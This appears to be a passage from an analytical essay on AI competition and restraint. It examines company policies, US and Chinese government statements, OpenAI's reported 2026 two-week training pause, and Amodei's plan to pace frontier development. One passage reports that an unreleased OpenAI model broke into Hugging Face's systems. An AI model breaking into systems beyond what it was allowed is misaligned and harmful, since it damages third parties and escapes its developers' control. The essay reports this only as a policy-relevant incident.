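In a footnote, Anthropic defines this kind of reasoning as taking account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" implies that Anthropic can't influence those risks, which doesn't fit well with the rest of its strategy. Amodei's "race to the top" is an attempt to influence them by showing that a careful company can succeed, so that others compete with it on safety. He has said that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

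Anthropic can consistently expect competitors to copy a cheap practice that attracts staff but not a pause that would lose them customers. But any influence it has on competitors could also do harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race too. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place, in which case Anthropic would need a different reason for being first.

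### What governments have written

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The recommendation contains no forecast of what China would do if the United States held back, or if it followed the recommendation. Germany couldn't respond to the original Manhattan Project because it was secret, but a public recommendation to Congress gives China advance notice of the programme.

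The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), opens with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the plan, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this lead is a matter of degree, and a country can lose it and win it back, so a short delay for testing wouldn't forfeit these benefits.

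Only part of the plan counts as racing. It directs agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding whether to give it AI-related funding. But it also calls for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of whether the most advanced models endanger national security. An official could carry out the research and testing whatever she believed about China.

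Chinese leaders have also cited their rivals' conduct as a reason for their own. In its 2017 plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It noted that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a national strategy, and gave this as a reason for China to do the same. In April 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should face up to the gaps in its AI and redouble its efforts. Both statements respond to what other countries had already done. They are good evidence that Chinese leaders want to catch up, but not that those leaders would skip safety tests to do it.

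When Chinese officials address foreigners, they talk more about cooperation. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the government announced in October 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition in AI, and that July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A country that is behind gains from shared technology and loses from export controls, so one would expect China to make these statements whether or not it was willing to slow down.

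In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it is known to have wanted, so the agreement is weak evidence that the United States and China could agree on something that required major concessions.

The table classifies these rules and statements by what the rival's conduct is supposed to justify.

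| Document | What the rival's conduct is a reason for | Observed or predicted? | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Stopping, and helping the rival | Predicted | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Relaxing safeguards | Observed | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) | Entering | Predicted | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (2026) | Not promising to pause alone | Predicted | Its executives, and in some cases its board and trust |
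| US-China commission (2024) | Starting a national AGI programme | Mostly predicted | The commission, then Congress |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Removing rules and building more | Observed, it claims | The White House |
| China's development plan (2017) | Entering | Observed | The State Council |

Everyone in the last column is either a competitor or part of a competitor's government. If a company or country exaggerates what its rival is doing, nobody can overrule it, and each can cite the others' documents as evidence.

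### OpenAI slows down first

In August 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, slowed down without waiting for its rivals. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

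OpenAI's announcement of a two-week pause in AI training contains no condition about what other companies do. OpenAI says that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security have to stay ahead of the risks, and that it wanted time to meet those standards. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development for safety reasons.

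A few days before this announcement, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had already started its two-week pause by then, but it kept its largest training run on hold even after its closest competitor said this. OpenAI said that it was dealing with dangers in its own laboratory, which it would have had even if Anthropic didn't exist. That reason doesn't fit the word "blinks" in the headline, which suggests a game of chicken between the two companies.

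OpenAI's pause disproves the forecast that no leading developer will slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI reports that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence about a long pause. It lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI says in another post that the pause "did not halt all research". A developer that cared only about profit might also have paused, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and angry customers. The pause should therefore only slightly raise the estimated chance that OpenAI would stop for a year over a danger that fell mostly on other people.

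### Amodei's plan

A month later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, though he wasn't asking companies to stop training them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
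2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two rest on the forecast in its scaling policy that others will carry on if one developer stops. That forecast was a reason not to promise to pause alone in February and a reason to seek an agreement in September. Because it is compatible with both conclusions, the forecast does little by itself to determine what a developer should do.

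Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Admitting evaluators is the easiest part of the plan, since a company can do it without slowing down, but it could still be useful. If the evaluators report honestly, each company can see whether the others are cutting corners, and in a stag hunt a company needs that reassurance before it holds back.

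Musk also forecast that research would probably not slow, although he said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not prevent accidents before release, such as when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

Amodei made his proposal after OpenAI's pause, but he attributes it to AI systems' growing role in building their successors and to the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving as they did in that attack could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the same accident frightened both companies, then Anthropic's change of mind isn't evidence that one company's restraint leads to another's. It does suggest that forecasts of racing should allow for accidents, which can change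 several developers' minds at once.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that a race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors that it could eventually serve a market worth $30 trillion.

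The leader in a race benefits if everyone slows down together, because the order stays the same. But Altman also supported the proposal, although by Karpf's account OpenAI is losing. The stronger part of Karpf's objection is that if the companies set the pace themselves, each still decides when its rivals have broken the agreement and when it may speed up again.

### How much time a lead can buy

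Amodei attached a condition to his plan, that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A rough calculation shows what this requires if China doesn't slow down:

1. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed.
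2. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month, so it is gone after 24 months.
3. In those 24 months the Americans make the progress they would otherwise have made in 12. They have gained 12 months for safety work.

If the Americans had a 12-month lead and stopped completely, China would catch up in 12 months. If they slowed down gradually instead, the time they gained before China caught up would still equal their initial lead. To gain two years, they would need a two-year lead, unless something also slowed China.

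This explains why Amodei combines the slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and with protection against model theft. If such measures cut Chinese developers to 75% of their previous speed, the lead in the example would last 48 months instead of 24. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and would slow down somewhat if the Americans released weaker ones. And the lead may be larger than a year. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is so far behind that a slowdown wouldn't endanger the West's position.

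The chip restrictions make the third step of the plan harder. *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Its editors would probably have been hostile anyway, but the plan does include technological barriers. Beijing is unlikely to see it as an offer of mutual restraint if American companies slow down only for as long as they can keep Chinese companies behind. Amodei could answer that without the restrictions, American companies could offer only a shorter slowdown and would have no reason to expect China to bargain.

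Trump rejected the slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a claim about the value of winning, not a forecast of what China will do. If it were true without qualification, the United States should race even against a rival that was holding back. It also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control. Alberto concludes from the two governments' reactions that the slowdown "ain't happening". He may well be right, but he is predicting from their first responses to a private citizen's proposal, when neither government had yet turned down an offer from the other.

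OpenAI also called for international agreement that September. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wants common standards partly to solve "collective action problems", in which everyone does worse because each acts alone. OpenAI also wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement by AI systems "unless and until it can be done safely". Unlike the clause in its framework, this sentence makes no exception if a rival goes first. It would be a much stronger commitment than the two-week pause if OpenAI kept to it after a competitor started.

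### From promises to laws

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moves from voluntary steps towards legislation. Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and is not "some fixed, random probability of disaster". They therefore have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to, and he says that how they build it matters enormously when "a sizable number of actors" can do so.

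That is a useful correction to forecasts that treat disaster as something that happens to developers. But Amodei takes the number of actors as given in that sentence, although it partly results from choices, including the choice to found Anthropic. A government can influence the number through licences or chip sales, for example, even if no single company can.

Amodei proposes principles for AI laws and lists what Anthropic has already done to follow them. thezvi describes the proposals as a minimum with at least five elements, and says Amodei doesn't want Congress to use them as an excuse for overriding other rules wholesale. Under such a law, an American company could no longer forecast that its American competitors would carry on if it slowed down, because the law would apply to them too. It could still make this forecast about Chinese companies.
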